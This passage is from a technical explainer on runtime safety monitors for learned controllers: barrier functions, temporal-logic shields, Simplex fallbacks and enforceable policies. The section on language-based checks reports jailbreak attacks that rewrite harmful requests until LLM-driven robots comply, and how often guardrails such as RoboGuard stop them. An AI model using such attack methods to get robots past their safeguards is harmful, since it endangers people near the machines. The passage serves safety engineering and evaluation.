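RSS has a threshold, and the policy is free to do as it likes until the gap falls below it. A control barrier function produces a more gradual intervention. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. The monitor then accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is, in the simplest case, a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. If every command satisfies the condition, $h$ shrinks no faster than an exponential decay, so it never reaches zero and the machine stays in the safe set.

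When the policy's command $u_{\text{nom}}$ violates the condition, the monitor looks for the closest command that satisfies it:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

For many machines the condition is linear in $u$, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond.

For the shuttle facing a stationary obstacle at distance $s$, a suitable function is the distance left over after braking, $h = s - 1 - v^2/8$, with a margin of 1 metre and braking at 4 metres per second squared. Latency is left out here to keep the formula short. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes an upper limit on the acceleration:

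$$u \le 4\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With the obstacle 13 metres away and a speed of 8 metres per second, $h$ is 4 metres. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the policy proposes a constant speed, the filter instead brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, it leaves the command alone and intervenes later. At $h = 0$ the limit on acceleration is −4 metres per second squared, which is full braking, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The formula leaves out latency, and a delay of 0.3 seconds could make the shuttle start braking up to 2.4 metres too late, which is more than the 1-metre margin.

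For a robot arm among household objects, $h$ has no short formula. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, compute it from sensor data while the robot works. Depth sensors map the occupied space, and the computer solves Poisson's equation on the free space. The solution is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive everywhere between them, so it can serve as $h$. The filter applies the barrier condition to several hundred points spread over the arm and any object it holds, then finds the joint velocities that follow the policy's plan as closely as these conditions allow.

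The speed of the calculation depends on the resolution of the map. One cycle took 262 milliseconds with a uniform 1-centimetre grid. The researchers therefore combined a 3-centimetre grid for the whole workspace with a 1-centimetre grid around the task, which reduced the cycle to 8.5 milliseconds.

They tested the filter in simulation on $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action policy, in 1,600 episodes with obstacles near the target or along the path. Each suite varies the scene layout (Spatial), the instruction (Goal), the target object (Object) or the number of steps (Long). The table gives task success and the share of episodes without a collision.

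| Suite | Success, unfiltered | Success, filtered | No collision, unfiltered | No collision, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 57.8% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 89.8% |
| Goal | 49.8% | 57.8% | 27.8% | 86.8% |
| Object | 49.5% | 39.0% | 26.8% | 94.2% |
| Long | 39.5% | 53.0% | 17.0% | 94.0% |
| All | 49.1% | 55.5% | 23.1% | 91.2% |

The filter usually raised task success, because a collision often ruins the task, but on the Object suite it lowered success by more than ten percentage points. Some of these failures occurred because the filter blocked contact with an object that the policy was directing the arm to pick up. An earlier filter, VLSA, protects only the end of the arm, against a single obstacle. In the same tests, the robot completed more tasks with VLSA (68.1%) but avoided collisions in only 73.0% of episodes. It completed about the same share of tasks without a collision under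 both filters, 52.1% with the new one and 54.4% with VLSA, so the additional protection mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks.

A filter with a proof of safety still allowed collisions in 8.8% of episodes, and Wilkinson and colleagues trace the collisions to broken assumptions. Some obstacles were never in the sensors' view. Some held objects slipped in the gripper, so the points that represented them were in the wrong place. In other cases the arm touched the simulator's simplified collision shapes, which extend beyond the visible objects, and then no longer moved at the commanded velocity. The proof covers the arm's motion only if the arm tracks that velocity closely.

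Moving obstacles add two limits. The map lags behind a fast object. Even with a perfect map, avoiding the object might require the arm to move faster than its motors allow, and then no command satisfies the condition. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests another filter for such policies, uses obstacles that cross their path in 1.5 seconds. These obstacles move more slowly than the arm, but fast enough that the filter must update their positions at every step, twenty times a second.

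The condition also assumes that the filter has accurate positions for the objects around it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters from data and ran each on 50 scenes per task. Filters given the true positions of obstacles completed more tasks than filters working from images, with similar or fewer collisions. With the image-based filters, collisions were still frequent on one grasping task and one wiping task.

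Published comparisons don't always include this difficulty. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter for mobile robots that uses only onboard observations, and compares it with two filters that receive the true position of the person walking nearby. This favours those two filters, so the comparison is fair to the new method, but their scores are weak evidence of how they would perform with a real camera.

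### Shields from temporal logic

Some rules concern the order of events more than distances. Suppose the shuttle's route crosses a tram line, and it must never stand on the tracks when a tram arrives. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{on tracks} \wedge \text{tram arrives})$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". A monitor that tested this formula only against the present moment would let the shuttle drive onto the tracks whenever no tram was there, even if a queue on the far side left no room to get off. A shield avoids this by working out in advance which states can still lead to a violation:

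1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a device with a finite number of states that keeps track of whether the rule still holds.
2. Engineers combine the automaton with a finite model of the shuttle and its surroundings. The model records whether the shuttle is before, on or past the tracks, whether there is room on the far side, and whether a tram is coming. It also lists every move that the shuttle and the surroundings can make.
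3. The program marks all states that violate the rule. It then marks each state from which the surroundings can force a marked state whatever the shuttle does, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. In operation, the shield lets a command through only if no move by the surroundings can then lead to a marked state.

In this model, being on the tracks behind a queue is a marked state, because a tram may come before the queue moves. The shield therefore blocks the command to drive onto the tracks until there is room on the far side. It works without any information about the policy, so the guarantee still holds after the policy is retrained.

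But the guarantee holds only within the model, and other road users may do things the model doesn't include. If a car from a side street takes the free space while the shuttle is crossing, the shuttle is stuck on the tracks even though the shield worked as designed. If the engineers added that move to the model, no crossing would be certain to succeed, and the shield would never let the shuttle cross. They therefore have to decide which behaviour to leave out of the model, much as anyone using RSS has to assume a limit on how hard other cars brake.

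The size of the model also limits shields. A model with ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states, but one with thirty has more than a billion. Shields therefore suit coarse decisions such as "enter" or "wait", and another check has to handle distances and speeds. A shield also relies on sensors to identify the current state, so it fails if a camera misses the queue.

A monitor can simulate the consequences of one command at a time instead of calculating all the states. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) uses this method for commands that threaten the mission without endangering anyone on the road. For example, a planner may skip a required checkpoint, cross a restricted zone or choose a detour that uses up the remaining fuel. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state and progress over the next few steps. It rejects the command if any predicted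 state is too close to a collision or the edge of the road, or makes the mission impossible to complete.

The experimenters injected faults into a planner's commands in a highway simulator and ran each method 108 times. The monitor raised the share of completed missions from 44% to 73% and cut the rate of restricted-zone violations from 31% to 15%. Methods that considered only driving safety had no information about the mission, so they detected none of the mission faults, and they completed between 40% and 48% of missions. The monitor checks for exactly the three kinds of fault that the experimenters injected, so it would probably do worse with others. In a smaller test of 36 runs with a learned driving policy, the monitor raised success from 28% to 75%.

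Without injected faults, the monitor rejected 8% of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead, the setting that Tsai and Hariri recommend, compared with 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. Missions succeeded in 83%, 67% and 100% of these runs, respectively. These success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting, too few to say which look-ahead distance causes the fewest false alarms. With injected faults, detection was not the main weakness, because the monitor had triggered the fallback in all 30 failed runs that the researchers analysed.

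### Consistency between images and movement

All the checks so far take the estimated state as given and test whether the command is safe in that state. A monitor can also use the machine's movement to test whether the images, the state and the commands are consistent with one another. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action policies on a robot arm.

ActFovea uses the arm's joint angles and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in each camera image and how it should be moving. It compares these predictions with the movement in the image and the age of the frame, and combines the differences into a risk score. Fixed rules then sort the disturbance by type. If the images are late or partly covered, the system builds several corrected versions, runs the policy on them, and compares the resulting plans with the recent motion in direction,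 size and smoothness. It can slow a doubtful plan or cut it short. If the images are frozen, it stops the arm.

Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with the policy $\pi_0$ on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes for each method and condition. Undisturbed, the policy completed about 93% of its tasks. A pattern laid over part of the images reduced this to 49.3%, and ActFovea restored it to 90.3%. Images that arrived three frames late reduced success to 76.2%, and ActFovea raised it to 86.0%. When the experimenters made the commands drift, success was 83.1% without ActFovea and 90.1% with it.

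The safeguard did not lower success on undisturbed tasks, so any false alarms it raised rarely caused a task to fail. False alarms did more harm with a cruder method that suspended the arm whenever the images were stale. Under constant delay, that method completed no tasks, although the unprotected policy completed three quarters of them.

With frozen images, the unprotected policy finished 3% of its tasks, by luck. ActFovea stopped the arm in all 2,000 episodes, on average two actions after it detected the fault. A version without the stopping mechanism continued for 259 actions.

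The researchers also tested the system without its check on plans. Under drifting commands, success fell to 81.9%, slightly worse than with no safeguard. When a pattern covered part of the images, success rose from 90.3% to 92.1%, so the check sometimes rejects plans that would have worked.

These results depend on conditions that may not hold in an attack or accident. ActFovea repairs a covered image by comparing it with earlier clean ones, so the disturbance must begin after the robot has started. It cannot detect changes made to the commands after they have passed the check. Stopping works well for an arm over a table, but the shuttle needs 8 metres of road to stop. Yu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee against collisions.

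### Learned and language-based checks

A plan can satisfy every rule about distance and still be dangerous, for example if it has a robot put a lit candle under a curtain. Detecting this kind of danger requires recognising what the objects are and what could happen to them. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a model that receives the proposed action and the camera image and judges whether the action is risky. If it is, the model also names the type of risk and the hazard. Its step-by-step evaluation uses action sequences that each contain exactly one risky step, so the precision measured there would not carry over to ordinary use, where hazards are rare.

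*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which combines a language model with temporal logic. RoboGuard starts from general rules in plain English, such as a rule against harming people. The language model uses these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to write specific formulas, for instance that the robot must not go to the region where a person is standing. The model does not receive the user's instructions, so a malicious instruction cannot influence it directly. A conventional program then turns the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it step by step. If the plan ends in an accepted state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns a plan that complies with the formulas.

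Unlike a full shield, RoboGuard checks the robot's plan without calculating every move its surroundings might make. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its output always satisfies the formulas, but not that the formulas express what the designer meant. In one test, RoboGuard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The formulas' quality depended on how the language model produced them. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

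The main experiments used 70 harmful requests, each in three simulated environments. An automated attack that rewrites requests until the robot complies succeeded in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could adapt to RoboGuard and inspect its internal state, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded with all 35 requests without RoboGuard and none with it. RoboGuard also let through all ten harmless tasks in that test, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

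An independent comparison, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produced much weaker results. It tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, which used the language model GPT-4o as its planner. The robot was given 300 dangerous instructions, disguised by five kinds of attack, and 300 harmless ones. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks ended in the intended harm, and with RoboGuard 23.9% did.

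The two studies used different robots, rules and hazards, which may explain much of the gap. RoboGuard's original rules covered privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, while the household test included electric shocks and poisoning. In the newer figures, RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of the attacks, so its interventions can account for at most 18 of the 24 percentage points by which harm fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again, but that leaves at least six points unexplained.

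Their comparison of four other guardrails shows how much protection interfered with harmless tasks. AgentSpec matches each action against fixed rules. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers. The figures here are for the versions that read the text of the plan. RoboSafe uses a language model to write conditions that it tests before every action.

| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in harm | Harmless instructions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
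|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it also blocked nearly everything else. A guardrail that blocked every instruction would prevent even more harm. Adding the camera image to EMBGuard's input reduced its false alarm rate from 31.1% to 19.4% but raised the rate of harm from 19.6% to 31.2%. The image seems to have made the classifier more lenient without making it better at telling dangerous plans from harmless ones.

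In Wang and colleagues' results, the position of the check mattered more than its strictness, at least for Llama Guard. When that classifier read the instruction, 20.1% of attacks ended in harm, about as many as when it read the plan, and it blocked only 2.7% of harmless instructions. This suggests that protection and usefulness are not inherently coupled, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

Speed also limits where such checks can be used. AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time, the classifiers took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task, RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds and RoboSafe took 22.8. Such a check could examine a new destination before the shuttle sets off, but not the steering, because even 0.12 seconds is longer than the 0.1 seconds between commands.

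## Switching to a fallback controller

When an output check rejects the policy's command, the fallback controller has to take over while it can still keep the machine safe. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, the pattern behind the shuttle's selector. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrates it on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

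The design combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. In the shuttle, the learned policy is the high-performance controller, and the output checks and selector form the decision module.

Lui Sha, who worked on the 1998 paper, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast program, prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items, and check whether the list it returns is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final result is always correct.

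A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. But the decision module only has to determine whether the fallback could still control the system after the command is carried out. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

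### The recoverable set

A decision module that waits for a violation before switching to the fallback may switch too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but which no controller can save. The module therefore needs the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on.

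The recoverable set depends on the fallback. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose fallback brakes at its maximum deceleration, $a_{\max}$. At speed $v$, the rover is in the recoverable set if its stopping distance, $v^2/(2a_{\max})$, is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A fallback that could also steer around obstacles would have a larger recoverable set but be harder to verify.

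Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the recoverable set and $\Delta$ the time between checks. The decision module accepts a command $u$ in state $x$ only if

$$\text{Reach}_{\le \Delta}(x,u) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

where the left-hand side is the set of all states that the machine could reach before the next check. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a slightly looser rule. The machine must be safe throughout the interval, but it has to be in the recoverable set only at the end, when the module can next switch.

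The proof is by induction. The shuttle starts at a stop, in a recoverable state. If the module accepts a command, the shuttle will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. If the module rejects the command, the fallback takes over from the current state, which the previous check showed to be recoverable.

As with a shield, the proof does not depend on how the policy works, so it still holds after the policy changes. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a mechanism does not remove the need for some confidence in the policy itself.

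The proof holds only if the model of the machine is accurate and the hardware works. Yang and colleagues state that Simplex is not intended to tolerate hardware failures. If the shuttle's brakes fail, the fallback controller can't use them either. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends the design to some physical failures with a more robust fallback and an additional monitor that can trigger the switch.

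The guarantee also covers only the limits engineers used to derive the set. A conventional Simplex monitor was among the methods that missed every mission fault in Tsai and Hariri's tests.

### The timing budget

The shuttle's stopping distance includes how far it travels in the 0.3 seconds between a measurement and when the brakes act. The table divides this time into plausible stages and also includes the braking that follows.

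| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and processing the measurement | 0.06 s | 0.48 m |
| Deciding | 0.04 s | 0.32 m |
| Waiting for the next decision, at worst | 0.10 s | 0.80 m |
| Switching to the fallback command | 0.02 s | 0.16 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 0.08 s | 0.64 m |
| Braking from 8 m/s at 4 m/s² | 2.00 s | 8.00 m |
| Total | 2.30 s | 10.40 m |

Adding the margin of 1 metre gives the 11.4 metres that the output check requires. The shuttle's state is in the recoverable set if the obstacle is at least 9.8 metres away. This distance consists of the 0.8 metres the shuttle covers after the module decides to switch and before the brakes act, the 8 metres it covers while braking, and the margin. The output check adds 0.8 metres because the measurement is already 0.1 seconds old, and another 0.8 metres because an accepted command stays in force until the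 next decision.

The required distance also depends on the command. If the policy outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle will be going faster and be closer to the obstacle at the next decision. Assuming the motor responds at once, the check then requires 11.8 metres. At a measured 11.6 metres, the module would let the shuttle hold its speed but not accelerate.

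Suppose the lidar measures 10.7 metres and the module rejects the command on time. The obstacle is 9.9 metres away when the decision is complete, and the shuttle stops 1.1 metres short of it. If another program occupies the processor and delays the decision by 0.2 seconds, the obstacle is only 8.3 metres away. The shuttle needs 8.8 metres to stop, even without the margin, so it has left the recoverable set. Although the decision was correct, the shuttle hits the obstacle at 2 metres per second.

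The selector can prevent this by treating a missing approval as a rejection. If no approval arrives by the deadline, it sends the fallback command, and a slow computation causes unnecessary braking instead of a collision. The selector then needs its own clock and must not depend on the processor that is late. (ISO 26262 has a related concept for faults, the fault-tolerant time interval.)

### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

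It is fairly easy to verify a fallback that brakes in a straight line, but much harder to verify one that has to steer through traffic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) The decision module checks each of the fallback's plans during operation instead:

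1. The policy proposes a command for the next step.
2. The fallback, which may itself be a neural network, adds a sequence of commands that should lead to a lasting safe condition.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to predict the effects of the whole sequence. If the sequence keeps the machine safe indefinitely, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.
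4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module removes that command from the sequence.

For the shuttle, a stored sequence might be to hold its speed for 0.1 seconds, brake to a stop and then keep the brakes on. If the next proposal is unsafe or late, the shuttle follows the next stored command, which is to brake.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the module accepts only safe ones. A module that rejected every new sequence would meet this condition, but the shuttle would never leave its stop. They therefore also prove a theorem that gives conditions under which the policy keeps full control: all its commands must be recoverable, the fallback must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module must recognise every safe sequence.

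Researchers tested the design in simulation on groups of F-16 aircraft heading for the same point. The fallback used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system meant for two aircraft. When three aircraft used the networks alone, two came within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. With the decision module, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet. A group of 15 aircraft also kept the required distance.

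The calculation can be too slow for a real flight. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could predict only about 7 seconds of their joint flight in the 2 seconds between decisions. Simpler machines are easier to predict, and for seven robots with small random disturbances, the module needed about 2 milliseconds to calculate all the states they could reach.

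On a road, the model would also have to include what other people might do after the check.

### Returning control to the policy

Phan and colleagues say that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control once it has taken over. Every false alarm would then end the shuttle's journey, but returning control as soon as the check passes can cause another problem.

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 metres per second and the lidar measures 11.3 metres, slightly less than the required distance. The fallback brakes for a tenth of a second, and the speed drops to 7.6 metres per second. The required distance is now 10.50 metres and the measured distance is 10.52, so the check passes. The policy resumes with a command to hold the speed. A tenth of a second later the distance is too short again, so the shuttle alternates between braking and cruising.

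Frequent switching between the policy and the fallback can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. Phan and colleagues propose two rules to limit switching. The module can simulate the policy for a number of steps and return control to it only if the policy would not trigger the fallback in that time. A simpler rule is to wait until the state is far enough from the boundary at which the module would switch to the fallback again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum time for which the fallback must stay in control.

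Phan and colleagues say that the choice of rule for switching back does not affect safety. This follows if the module still applies the full acceptance rule at every step, because then no command it accepts can take the machine out of the recoverable set. Repeated switching could do more harm in a design that checks only the current state.

A policy that regains control may repeat its mistake. In the same study, the policy keeps proposing commands while the fallback drives, and the system retrains it on the simulated results of those commands. However, a policy trained with a fallback that corrects its mistakes can remain dependent on it. In tests with an inverted pendulum, some policies learned from the safe commands that the fallback substituted for their bad ones. After a million training steps, these policies still produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while policies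 penalized for each bad command produced none.

### When stopping is dangerous

An industrial press is safe once its power is off, and a robot arm can usually stop where it is. But a car on a motorway cannot reach a safe state by switching off. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it would roll on without steering or brakes, and even if it stopped in its lane, it would be in the path of fast traffic.

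Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car's safe sequence could be to steer to the side of the road and stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and slowing at 2 metres per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. During that time, the fallback needs steering, brakes, power and reliable information about the neighbouring lane and the roadside. Engineers use the term "fail-operational" for a system that must keep working after a fault. The fallback in such a system must itself be able to drive the car, and its sensors must keep working despite whatever made the policy unsafe.

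Braking when there is no hazard can also cause an accident. Suppose a false alarm makes the car brake at 8 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second, with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of 12 metres per second (43 km/h). Under the RSS rules, the driver behind is at fault for following too closely, but the collision would not have happened without the false alarm.

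If the fallback brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, the gap shrinks by only 5.4 metres and the cars do not touch. But the first car needs 150 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres under hard braking, so the monitor has to detect hazards much earlier. Designers have to consider both the road ahead and the traffic behind when choosing how hard the fallback brakes.

False alarms can increase the total risk even if most of them are harmless. In the earlier example with persistent false alarms, the shuttle made about 1,600 needless stops for each real hazard. If one in 1,000 of those stops led to a rear-end collision, the monitor would cause about 1.6 collisions for each real hazard.

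### Tests with learned controllers

The fallback can help only if a fault in the policy's software cannot disable it. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) separate the policy from the fallback with a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides one computer's processors and memory between them. One part runs the policy, a neural network with no direct access to the motors, and the other runs the monitor and the fallback.

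Their first test used an inverted pendulum, which must be kept upright on a moving arm. They estimated the recoverable set as the states $x$ for which $x^\top P x < 1$, where $P$ is a matrix they calculated from a model of the pendulum. The fallback takes over when $x^\top P x$ reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. After a push, the pendulum was losing its balance under the neural network's control when the monitor switched to the fallback, which stabilised it.

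The system sends the pendulum a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the longest wait for a command from the neural network was 3.976 milliseconds, which leaves a margin of 0.6%. Because 10,000 cycles take only 40 seconds, longer operation might well produce a late command. The monitor can detect this and switch to the fallback controller, so an overrun should reduce performance before it compromises safety.

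Nesti and colleagues also omitted the part of the switching rule that predicts the next state, so their monitor checks only the current one. They acknowledge that a guarantee of stability requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the problem it guards against never occurred in their experiments. Their demonstration worked, but it lacks the guarantee of the original design.

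In the second test, a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second drove along a corridor. As obstacles came closer, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 0.1-second cycle. When they simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands, the fallback limited the speed in several places, and the rover completed the course without a collision.

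This attack did not test the isolation between the two parts of the rover's computer. The researchers changed a value that the neural network's software was designed to accept from outside, and did not try to break from one part into the other. The protected part also ran Linux and ROS 2, which are far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required of a reference monitor. The results are individual runs, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

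The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front zone because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. The smaller zones gave less protection at high speed.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS examined this trade-off on a larger scale for Hitachi. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that learned to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in different ways. The researchers surrounded the learned policy with several protective measures, which they call a safety envelope, and ran 10,000 scenarios. They recorded how often the arm finished safely and how often it completed its task.

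Each measure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the policy would have completed the task safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the loss of productivity acceptable, though it gives no percentages for safety or completed tasks, so readers cannot judge how much the added safety reduced productivity. The results also come from a simulation in which needless stops did not endanger anyone.

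### Collision avoidance on military aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed with Lockheed Martin, has used the same principle on F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the pilot is the unverified controller. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant.

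Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. An apparently older count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an intact aircraft into the ground. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

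These rescues are stronger evidence than a simulation because they involved real aircraft in service. But the counts come from the organisations that developed the system. They leave out needless interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent, and nobody can calculate its error rates without that information.

Needless interventions are a problem in combat aircraft too, since an unexpected pull-up can disrupt a mission or endanger nearby aircraft. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

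The shuttle's task is harder than the aircraft's in one respect, because a car has to predict the movements of other people and the space it needs for its escape may be occupied. An aircraft has to avoid the ground, which engineers can store in a map because it does not move, and it can keep flying after it pulls up.

In civil aviation, the standard practice ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft systems with functions too complex for conventional assurance. A safety monitor must watch the complex function and switch to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the hazard requires, but the complex function can meet a lower one.

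Sha gives an example of such a division from flight control. A guidance system certified only to Level C sends steering commands to an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level. The flight control system as a whole still has to meet Level A.

### What vehicle developers say they do

Car companies describe similar layers of protection, but their statements are weaker evidence than an independent assessment. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* says that its customers can achieve the highest levels of safety by using diverse and redundant computing hardware, sensors and software. NVIDIA favours end-to-end driving, in which one large model turns sensor data into a planned path, and recommends adding guardrails and estimates of uncertainty to generative AI.

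A classical driving stack, with separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, could run in parallel with an end-to-end model and take over from it. This would provide diversity, but not necessarily a verified fallback. NVIDIA notes that the older modular approach also uses several neural networks for perception. Engineers might understand the stack's recoverable set no better than the model's. They could use the Black-Box Simplex method to check each of the stack's plans, but the check would need reliable information about the road from another source. If the stack and the model used the same cameras, dirt or glare could mislead both.

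Waymo's onboard validation layer, as the company describes it, corresponds to the decision module in Simplex. To assess the rest of the design, an engineer would need to know what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, and whether each trajectory the layer accepts leaves the car a safe way to stop. On a flooded road, the layer has to reject the trajectory before the car reaches the water, because a fallback that brakes later may stop the car in it.

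## Which properties a monitor can enforce

A monitor with a good fallback can keep the shuttle from running into an obstacle, but it cannot make the shuttle reach the next stop. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a limit of this kind for all mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop the system before a forbidden one. These mechanisms, which include reference monitors and firewalls, can enforce only safety properties, requirements whose violation always shows within a finite stretch of behaviour.

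In the technical sense used here, a safety property states that a particular thing never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous. For example, "The shuttle never plays music after ten at night" is a safety property, but "The shuttle eventually takes an injured passenger to hospital" is not, even though a life may depend on it.

### Schneider's three conditions

Schneider represents a run of the system as a sequence of steps $\sigma$, which may be finite or infinite. $\Psi$ is the set of all conceivable runs, $\Psi^-$ is the set of the finite ones, and $\hat P(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ is acceptable. A mechanism that only watches and stops can enforce a policy $\mathcal P$ only if three conditions hold:

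1. The policy judges each run by itself. If $\Pi$ is the set of runs that the system can produce, then $\mathcal P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat P(\sigma)$.
2. No continuation can repair an unacceptable beginning: $\forall \tau \in \Psi^-:\ \neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma \in \Psi:\ \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$.
3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps: $\forall \sigma \in \Psi:\ \neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat P(\sigma[..i])$, where $\sigma[..i]$ stands for the first $i$ steps.

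The first condition rules out properties that compare runs. "The shuttle brakes as early for a pedestrian in dark clothes as it would have for the same person in light clothes" fails this condition because the monitor observes only what happened. The second condition follows from the monitor's lack of information about the future. A run may end at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will make up for it. Without the third condition, a run could be unacceptable as a whole without ever reaching a point at which the monitor would intervene.

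Monitors of this kind combine easily. If one enforces a speed limit and another a minimum distance, the two together enforce both. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces every laxer one, but it blocks driving that the laxer rules would allow. For example, a monitor that never let the shuttle leave its stop would enforce any rule about how the shuttle drives, but it would make the shuttle useless.

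In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) therefore ask for two qualities in a monitor. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves unchanged the runs that already obey the rule. The monitor of the stationary shuttle is sound but not transparent.

### A security automaton for the doors

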